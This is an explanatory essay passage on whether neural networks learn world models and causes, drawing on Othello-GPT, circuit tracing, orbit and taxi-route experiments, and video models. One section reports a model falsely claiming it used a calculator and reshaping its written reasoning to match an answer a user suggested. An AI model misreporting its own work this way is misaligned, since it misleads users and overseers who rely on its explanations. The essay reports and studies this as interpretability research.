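An edit can also break the network. In an experiment in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), edits changed what a probe read and also changed the network's answers, but almost never to the answers that should have followed. Edits to a quantity irrelevant to the answer did just as much damage. An editing experiment is therefore convincing only if the output changes to the result the researchers predicted. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a formal version of this test. Researchers write down a causal model of the steps they think the network takes, make matching changes in the model and the network, and count how often the two give the same output.

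### A network trained on lists of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows only the squares where players put discs, so to work out a disc's colour later in the game, one has to know which moves flipped it.

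Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games, without giving it the board or the rules. A program had generated the games by picking legal moves at random. After training, the move that the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that the network hadn't memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

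They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A nonlinear probe got as few as 1.7% of the squares wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got about 26% wrong. Linear probes got at least 20% wrong.

Li and colleagues edited the network's activity until the probe showed a board with one disc's colour changed. If the network uses the board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. They counted the illegal moves among its top predictions and the legal moves missing from them. They also tested boards that no legal game can produce, which the network could not have learned from its training games.

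*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A disc marked "mine" is black on black's turn and white on white's turn, and no weighted sum of the label and the turn can give the colour. When the researchers trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose to 99.6%. They could then edit the network's internal board by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activity.

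| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can produce | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by simple addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by simple addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |

A probe's accuracy means little unless we know how much of the answer is obvious from the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that a predictor that knows who placed each disc but ignores all flips gets about 80% of the squares right. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline. The probe for "mine" and "yours" closed more than 90% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so the network must be keeping track of flips.

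Garg applied the same check to a study reporting that the language model Llama-2 represents where places are. On a world map, the spelling of a place's name predicted its location fairly well, but Llama-2's activity predicted it much better. Within New York City, Llama-2's activity was not clearly better than spelling at predicting location.

The Othello experiments are strong evidence that a network can represent states of the world and use them. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

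### Is a board made of local rules still a board?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its record of the board and then using this record to predict legal moves. A rival reading is that it does both with a large collection of narrow rules, like the ones researchers found in Llama's arithmetic.

There is good evidence for such rules. One responds when a player has put a disc on A4 and the next two squares in the row are occupied. It shifts the network's record of those two squares and the one after them towards showing all three as one player's. This is sometimes a mistake, which later layers correct. Hundreds of individual units in the second half of the network respond to specific arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal.

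These findings are compatible with the claim that the network represents the board, because that claim doesn't depend on how the network works the board out. An ordinary computer program for finding legal moves also makes a long series of small checks, one square at a time. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay a game of up to 60 moves one by one, and applying many rules in parallel may be close to the best it can do. The local rules do count against the stronger claim that the network learned Othello as a person would explain it, with one rule that applies everywhere on the board.

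The network's internal board also doesn't explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board. Late in the game most squares are full, so cruder clues may be enough. Even then, editing the board changed the predictions to match almost perfectly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes a formal definition of a world model and treats Othello-GPT as having one while also relying on brittle rules of thumb.

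Li and colleagues also trained a version of the network on championship games, and the results for it are more damaging. It predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises later tests by Vafa and colleagues, which found that this version would predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another, even though both sequences led to the same board and so allowed the same moves. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games did not have this fault.

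Whether a network learns a reliable model of the board depends on its training data. The championship version trained on about 112,000 games, far fewer than 20 million, and experts play only a narrow range of moves. A network can predict such games fairly well using shortcuts, habits of play that fail in unfamiliar positions.

### From Dallas to Austin

A chatbot's network is far larger than Othello-GPT, and nobody knows in advance which quantities to look for in it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Researchers at Anthropic trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", units that are usually inactive and often respond to a recognisable concept. They could then graph how the features influenced one another and the output for a given prompt, a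 method called circuit tracing. Because the graph describes the imitation, they tested its predictions by editing the original model.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered "Austin". It could have memorised this as a single fact, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The edits confirmed the main steps:

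| Edit | Output |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the features for Dallas | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace the features for Texas with those for California | Sacramento |

The last edit is the most informative because the prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a model that had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would not have switched to Sacramento. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using the memorised link as well.

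This experiment shows that the model can combine two facts about the world in the right order. It doesn't show that the model represents causes in the world, since Dallas doesn't cause Austin to be the capital of Texas. Texas acts as a cause only inside the network, where its representation is a step toward the answer.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model produces one token at a time, but it can represent possible last words for a line of verse before it starts writing the line. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

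When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". The edit also changed words in the middle of the line, so the model had chosen earlier words to suit the last one. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, and can't tell whether the model didn't plan in the rest or their method missed the plans.

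This is evidence against Fletcher's claim that AI can't make plans. A planned rhyme represents something the network will write, not a cause in the outside world, but it does control the steps that lead up to that text.

Hanna and Ameisen later looked for planning in models that anyone can download. They counted a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word caused it to produce both that word and earlier words that fit it. They used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" because "accountant" is coming. Only models with at least 14 billion weights did this reliably. Suppressing the features for the coming word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in models that had failed made it more likely. However, even the larger Qwen3 models seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets.

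*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that editing the activity from which a probe can read information does not always change a model's output. Ma and Rui studied couplets in three families of models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new line switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same edit had almost no effect.

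Those two models could still rhyme, but they used the last word of the first line, and editing the activity there changed the rhyme. They did not use the information present at the line break. The figure for Gemma comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the result varied from 40% to 90% between them.

By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The disagreement is partly about what counts as "planning". *What's the plan?* looks for preparation for a whole family of rhymes, while Hanna and Ameisen look for one particular word that shapes the words before it. Claude 3.5 Haiku met the stricter standard in the carrot poem, but that doesn't mean every language model does.

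### When the explanation doesn't match the computation

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the model's computations with its explanations of them. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features computed an approximate sum, near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Combining these results gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

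Another problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but the model couldn't work out the cosine. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. When they then told it that a person had got 4 as the final answer, the model worked backwards from 4 and reported that the cosine was 0.8. When they suggested a different answer, the written steps changed to match. On an easier problem, which involved the square root of 0.64, the model did use the steps it wrote down, and a misleading suggestion didn't change the result.

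A model's written reasoning about causes is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its answer. A chatbot might explain that Bob buys both items because he wants clean teeth, even if it reached its conclusion another way. People's explanations are unreliable too, as the experiments on zips and flush toilets showed. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes using circuit tracing to find written reasoning that doesn't match the model's internal computation.

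Lindsey and colleagues report that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, so the examples show that the mechanisms exist but not how common they are. Even in the successful cases, they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and the method doesn't explain why attention heads copy information from one place and not another. Failing to find a causal model with this method would therefore be very weak evidence that the network lacks one. Grouping and labelling the features also took a lot of manual work, which *ADAG* (2026) aims to automate.

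### Looking for causes in the world

The claim that networks represent what causes what in the world has had much less direct testing. The Othello edits come closer to testing it than the Dallas edits do. Changing a disc's colour inside the network is like turning over a disc on a real board, and the predicted moves change as the legal moves would. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network records which discs the latest move flipped. When they removed one of these records, the predictions mostly changed to suit a board where that flip hadn't happened, with an average of 0.49 errors instead of 1.69. Within the game, this part of the network works much like a causal model.

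But causes are easy to learn from these Othello games. The moves determine the board, so nothing is hidden, and a program chose the moves at random, much as a coin toss decides who gets free toothpaste in an experiment. In championship games, a player's plan can influence both an early move and a later one, which makes it a confounder. The network's success with random games therefore doesn't conflict with the hierarchy theorem, and it doesn't show that a network could find the causes behind the shop's receipts.

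Cao and colleagues looked for the rules of Othello in the network trained on random games. Linear probes of the network's activity could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, failed to trap any discs or was made out of turn. The researchers did not edit this activity, so they don't yet know whether the network uses it.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations. This is closer to representing the consequences of an action, although again only within a game with fixed rules.

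*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) describes a small, simplified transformer trained on artificial sequences in which some tokens depended on earlier ones. In one set of sequences, the second token depended on the first, the fourth on the third, and so on. After training, one block of the network's weights matched the table of which positions influenced which. The network had learned the causal diagram from passive data, but it didn't have to discover the direction of each influence, because tokens could depend only on earlier ones.

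*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) argues that a transformer's attention implies a separate causal model for every sequence it processes. In the paper's test, a network trained on real games had to continue sequences of random legal moves. It made legal moves more often when its attention implied a clear causal structure. A third factor could explain this correlation. For instance, familiar positions might produce both clearer attention and more legal moves.

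*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, but points out that a system can reason well with a model of the world and still lack a particular way of getting a new one. This distinction matters for Fletcher's argument because editing experiments can show that a network uses a causal model, but not that it would think of the habit model when the shared-motive model failed.

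A good test of whether a network represents causes would check that edits to its internal state have the right consequences and no others. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a demanding standard for networks that predict how a system develops. An edit must produce the correct later course of events, not just change the next reading, and it must outperform random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target.

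Researchers could apply the same idea to a language model given a story about Bob. In one version, Bob chooses to buy toothpaste. Strengthening the model's features for that purchase should raise the probability it assigns to Bob wanting clean teeth, and therefore to his buying a toothbrush. In the other version, the shop gives toothpaste to everyone, and strengthening the features for Bob's free tube should change neither probability. If the network had only linked toothpaste with toothbrushes, strengthening the features would raise the probability of a toothbrush purchase in both versions.

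## World models and the laws behind the data

Researchers often say that Othello-GPT has a world model, because it keeps an internal record of the board. But the term has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use it for video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict future observations and actions together. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it precisely, as an estimate, with limited error, of

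P(next state | current state, action)

for every state and action. A record of the board alone wouldn't qualify, because it describes a state and not how states change.

A network can predict its data well, track the true state of a system, and learn the rule that turns one state into the next. These three abilities are easy to confuse, but only the rule should still work in conditions that training didn't cover.

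A model can predict well without tracking the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Tracking the state also doesn't require knowing the rule that governs it. Someone with a telescope can record where every planet is tonight without knowing what keeps the planets in orbit.

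### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict an undisturbed planet. But if an asteroid knocked the planet off course, its old ellipse would no longer apply, while Newton's law would still give the new path. The law can therefore answer questions about interventions.

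Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. In new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.)

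The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. A much simpler method did well with equally few examples. It was given the true state of the system and estimated the force at each point from the forces at the two most similar known points.

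In a larger test, they trained the network on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's answers in five samples of new systems:

| Sample | Best-fitting formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
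| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas leave out distance. The formulas are only the program's best short descriptions of bad answers, so their details matter less than the fact that the formula changed with every sample. When a model with access to the true state learned the same task, the search found Newton's law each time.

A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit, so the network may not have been able to infer the planets' masses. To allow for this, the researchers included two true force values from each test orbit in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses, and the search still found a false law.

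The force task is one example of a more general method, which Vafa, Chang and their colleagues call an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way and not another. Someone who sees that y is 3 when x is 1, and 6 when x is 2, will probably guess 9 when x is 3, although infinitely many curves pass through the first two points. A learner that had grasped Newton's mechanics should extend new examples according to the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, since these determine what happens next. The test has four steps:

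1. A program invents a quantity that depends only on this state.
2. The researchers train a copy of the network on 100 examples of the quantity.
3. They repeat this for 100 invented quantities, with a fresh copy each time.
4. They check whether the copies give similar answers for similar states and different answers for different states.

The orbit network failed both by giving similar answers for very different states and by giving different answers for similar ones. In Othello, networks tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. Predicting a legal move requires only information about which moves are allowed.

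The probe measures whether a network uses a law when it learns a new task. A network might represent the law in some form and still fail to use it on the new task, so a bad result doesn't prove that the network lacks it.

### The same problem with a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to the way the network received positions. The 2025 experiment had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Tokens start training with random numbers attached, so at first the tokens for two neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those for two at opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn from the data which intervals are close together, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance. It had learned them only roughly. When Liu and colleagues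 tried to read the coordinates off its tokens, they got an R² of about 0.86.

More data helps, but finer intervals need more of it. A formula that Liu and colleagues fitted to experiments with simple waves implies that doubling the number of intervals takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Entering coordinates as plain numbers avoids this problem, but the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, so small errors build up until the predicted planet crashes into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more robust to these errors, and it predicted better than the best networks that used tokens.

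The researchers also changed how much of the past the network could see. For a planet going round a known sun, two positions are enough to work out the next one, at least approximately:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The acceleration comes from gravity and depends only on the current position. The network's internal activity depended strongly on whether it saw two positions or 100:

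| | 2 positions | 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force, read off by a probe (R²) | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Dimensions of the ellipse, read off by a probe (R²) | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error when predicting far ahead | Higher | Lower |

Given two positions, the network had an almost exact value for the force, without being given Newton's law. An ordinary network trained only to reduce prediction error can therefore learn the force that drives the motion. Given 100 positions, the network seems to have fitted an ellipse to the path and continued the curve.

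But the network that fitted ellipses predicted better, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Someone who chose by prediction error alone would have picked the network that represented the force less accurately. Training can produce a network that learns the mechanism, but it doesn't favor the mechanism when a description of the pattern predicts better. This is a more serious problem for neural networks than premise 2, the idea that training can only add correlations.

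Limiting the network to two positions also contributed to the result. It built in the assumption that only the immediate past matters, which is correct for planets but which the network didn't discover. All of Liu and colleagues' planets also orbited the same sun. In the 2025 data the suns had different masses, and two positions of a planet can't reveal its sun's mass, so a network limited to two positions could not have predicted those orbits accurately. It would have needed at least three. The evidence for the force also comes from probes, without the edits to the network that would show whether it uses the force.

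### Taxi routes and detours

The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues used a system with simpler rules, a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers on lists of directions, such as "north, north-west, east", that lead from a starting point to a destination. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, and another from routes that wandered at random.

The shortest-route network looked excellent. It found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a probe could read its current intersection with 91% accuracy. The researchers then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. They counted how often it still reached the destination by real streets:

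| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A driver with a map would cope with one wrong turn. The random-route network coped much better than the other networks, but it failed a stricter test. Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations, but in this network they did so only about half the time. The map the researchers drew from its routes contained impossible streets, some of which would have needed flyovers. They concluded that the networks were very far from having learned the map of New York.

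Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-route network. They could reliably read the current intersection from the network's activity for 99.6% of intersections, and could use a probe to predict where 89% of the legal moves would lead. To test whether the network used this map, they changed its record of its position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 200 tests, the network made the correct final move from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used random intersections instead.

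The network failed because it sometimes misidentified its position on the map. Its training trips began about nine moves from the destination, while trips in one of the hardest tests typically began 32 moves away. On long trips, the signal for the correct intersection grew weaker, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The network had the rule but didn't always apply it from the right position, so judging it by its routes alone made its map look much worse than it was.

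The shortest-route network had no such map. The same method could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in it. This network was smaller and trained on fewer trips, but size doesn't explain the difference. Another network, as large as the random-route one and trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, also did badly. Shortest routes never include a wrong turn, so unlike random routes, they contain no information about how to recover from one.

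### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that for a certain class of tasks, any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Experiments on particular networks can't show this, because they can't rule out that some other network could adapt to such changes without causal knowledge.

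The toothpaste shop illustrates why. Suppose an agent bets on whether the next customer will buy a brush, and learns that everyone is getting free toothpaste. If the shared-motive model is true, the chance is 40% and the agent should bet against a purchase. If the direct-cause model is true, the chance is 58% and the agent should bet on one. An agent that bets well in both cases must be sensitive to which model is true.

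Combining changes reveals the exact probability. Suppose the shop also makes a random share q of customers buy a brush. Under the shared-motive model, the chance of a purchase is

q + (1 − q) × 0.4

This reaches 50% when q is one sixth. If the agent switches its bet at exactly that point, an observer can infer that the agent estimates the effect of free toothpaste at 40%. By testing the agent with many changes, the observer can reconstruct the causal diagram, with its probabilities, for everything that influences the agent's success. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains that, intuitively, the agent has to know what affects its success, what affects those things, and so on.

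The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The changes can affect any relevant variable, and the agent has to do well under all mixtures of them.
- The agent knows what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decisions don't affect the environment.

Richens and Everitt also prove that if the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, an observer can still recover a slightly inaccurate causal model that may omit some weak influences. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove the last assumption in the list, which excluded most real tasks.

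The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues is about new goals instead of new conditions. It covers agents that can achieve long sequences of goals in a fully observable environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where every state can be reached from every other. In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals, and its first move indicates which one is more achievable. For example, if a door sometimes sticks, one goal could be for it to open at most 20 times in 50 pushes, and the other for it to open more than 20 times. Changing the number 20 until the agent switches goals reveals roughly how often the door opens.

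If P is the true probability of a change of state, the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of goals the agent can achieve in sequence and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on sequences of 51 goals, the error for a fifty-fifty event is at most 11 percentage points. For sequences of 501 goals, it is about 3 points. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any world model.

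Richens and colleagues tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent violated an assumption of the theorem by failing completely at some goals, but they still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with hidden information and randomness, and to less general agents.

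Achieving new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new conditions. If two quantities always change in the same step, an agent can predict what its actions will do to both without knowing which influences the other, but it would need to know this if someone started controlling one of them from outside.

Neither theorem shows that any existing AI system meets its conditions. A chatbot that does well on familiar problems and badly on unusual ones could lack much of the causal model. "Learned" also has a weak meaning here, because the theorems show only that an observer could recover the model from the agent's choices. An agent that looked up correct decisions in an enormous table would count as having learned the model, even if it never used the model to reason. Richens and Everitt add that training can't produce an agent that meets their theorem's conditions if the training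 data don't determine the causal model, so the theorem doesn't remove the limits of passive data.

The theorems make it easier to test whether computers can represent causes. If none can, as Fletcher argues, then no computer will adapt well across all the changes that the first theorem covers.

### Do video models learn physics?

Video generators train on huge amounts of film, and their output can look convincing even when the physics is wrong. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts examined five leading models' videos of scenes where physics matters and found at least one physical error in 83.3% of those shown from an outside viewpoint and 93.5% of the first-person ones. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested eight models on 40 tasks by measuring quantities such as positions and angles, and also found that smooth motion was often physically wrong.

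A more direct test of causal knowledge is to change a condition and see whether the motion changes correctly. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way. The prompts specified gravity, friction and starting speed, and the researchers used a simulator to find the values that best matched each generated video. The correlation between the requested gravity and the gravity in the videos ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 for physically correct videos. MiniMax-H3 had the smallest gravity errors of the ten, but in one video meant to have the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, objects moved as if gravity were 11.8, more than on Earth.

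The researchers also used pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a sliding book tips a can onto a shelf only if the book moves fast enough. The best model got both outcomes right in 42% of the cases that could be evaluated.

These models had to connect a number in a prompt with a kind of motion, but ordinary film is rarely labeled with a value for gravity. Some failures may therefore reflect missing training data rather than an inability to learn physics. When the researchers trained a model further on simulated videos with known gravity, friction and speed, its errors fell, even for types of interaction that those videos didn't include.

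Video models can learn physical laws with surprising accuracy when they are trained on the right data. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six models on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Given the ceiling's movement, the models had to predict how the lamp would swing. The training did not reward them for obeying any physical law. None of the six could produce a normal swing before this training, but all of them afterwards reproduced resonance, the large swings that occur when the shaking matches the lamp's natural rhythm.

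A pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, about 7% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. Five of the six models also reproduced this subtler effect, though it accounted for less than 1% of the movement in the training videos by the researchers' measure. The researchers also halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through, changes that never occurred in training. The most accurate model, Wan, followed the change correctly in 60 of 63 cases.

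In the same experiment, another model, Hunyuan, received a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, and the lamp stayed frozen in the air. When the model received two seconds of a real swing ending in the same position, the lamp kept swinging correctly. The model had learned how lamps swing but couldn't predict from one picture how this lamp would move.

These videos made the causes unusually easy to learn. The ceiling moves the lamp but not the reverse, and no hidden factor influences both. As with the random Othello games, the passive records were almost as informative as an experiment.

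### What action labels add

A film of people moving cups shows what cups tend to do next. If people push a cup left half of the time and right the other half, a model trained on film alone can predict only that both are equally likely. If the data also record each push, the model can learn

P(next scene | current scene, action)

and so predict where the cup will go after each possible push. This is what a robot needs in order to choose one.

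Surprisingly little data of this kind may be enough. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model from Meta that first trained on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. It learned to predict missing parts of a video in its own internal representation, not pixel by pixel. The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a version that takes actions into account. With this model, robot arms in two laboratories could pick up and place objects without training for those tasks. Each arm received a picture of the goal and planned by using the model to predict where its movements would lead. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this approach as learning which aspects of the future are predictable instead of reconstructing every detail. A successor, *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), uses such predictive representations to build "world-action models".

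Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a text description and lets a user move around in it at 24 frames per second. Each new frame depends on what the user does, and the scene stays consistent for a few minutes.

Other systems use a world model to practise. The version of Dreamer described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft by playing it, and every copy the researchers trained succeeded within 100 million steps. A later version, Dreamer 4, never played the game during training. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it learned a world model with 1.6 billion weights from recordings, practised inside this model, and became the first agent to get diamonds from recorded data alone. It clearly outperformed an earlier agent by OpenAI while using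 100 times less data.

Dreamer 4 learned from passive data, since it had no influence on what the recordings contained. But the recordings included the results of players' actions, so it could learn from interventions it hadn't made, as people do when they watch someone else try something.

Action labels don't remove confounding, because people usually have reasons for what they do. Suppose a recorded driver brakes whenever he sees a child about to step into the road, and the camera shows the child only a moment later. A model trained on the recordings could learn that braking makes children appear. Minecraft players act mostly on what is on the screen, which the model also receives, so this mistake is less likely there. Recordings in which the car sometimes brakes at random would help the driving model avoid it.

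## Whether AI agents can find causes by experiment

A self-driving car that sometimes brakes at random can learn that braking doesn't make children appear. According to premise 4, people learn about causes this way, by acting and watching what happens. Many AI systems can now act too, both during training and in use, so the comparison with people now depends on how well these systems use experiments, not on whether they can run them.

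### Training on the results of actions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Suppose the toothpaste shop lets such a program decide which customers get a free tube. Its reward is the profit on any toothbrush the customer buys, minus the cost of the tube. At first the program chooses at random.

If the shared-motive model is true, the tubes cost money and sell nothing, so training makes the program stop giving them away.

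The program can't detect who wants clean teeth, so that wish has no influence on who gets a free tube of toothpaste, just as it would have none if a coin toss decided. Each of the program's actions is therefore an intervention in Pearl's sense.

Developers now train many language models partly this way. After a model has learned to predict text, it attempts tasks such as writing a program, and gets a reward if the program works. The claim about systems that learn only from passive data therefore doesn't apply to these models.

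The shop's program still learns very little about causes. It finds out that giving away toothpaste doesn't pay, but not why, so it would have to start again if the shop considered giving away dental floss. A model's weights also usually stay fixed once it is in use, so to investigate an unfamiliar system, an agent needs a general method of experimenting that it can apply without further training.

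### An imitator that learned to experiment

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested whether a network that never acted during training could learn how to find causes by experiment. They compare this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments.

A transformer was trained to imitate recordings of an expert program. In each recording, the expert was given a new system of five variables, A to E. It set each variable in turn and observed what changed. It then had to make one of the variables as high as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best intervention.

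In the training systems, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act on new systems in which the strongest influence on E came through D. The network carried out the experiments, used the unfamiliar link and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more often than simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had coincided with the highest value of the target.

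In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to test only those five, once each, even when it had never seen the expert test that set.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. The model could alter objects that differed in colour, shape and texture to find out which one of these properties mattered. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which, say, colour or shape mattered. It could then solve a case in which texture mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

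The training data were passive, in that the learner had no influence on them, but they included the results of an expert's interventions. Pearl argued in 2018 that a system optimising any property of observed data could not reason about experiments. Lampinen and colleagues reply that experimental results are still more than observations when someone reads about them instead of doing the experiment.

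This doesn't refute the claim about passive data. The training data contained no influence of D on E, and the network could find it in the new systems only by intervening. The study shows that a network trained only on records can learn how to experiment. But the systems were small, and the network could only set variables from a fixed list, so it never had to come up with a new variable to change.

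### Blicket detectors for machines

Researchers can give people and AI agents the same experiment using psychologists' blicket detector, a box that lights up for certain blocks. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Eliza Kosoy, Alison Gopnik and colleagues let young children explore an online version. The children turned the detector on in less than 30 seconds but kept testing it, which suggests that they also wanted to know how it worked.

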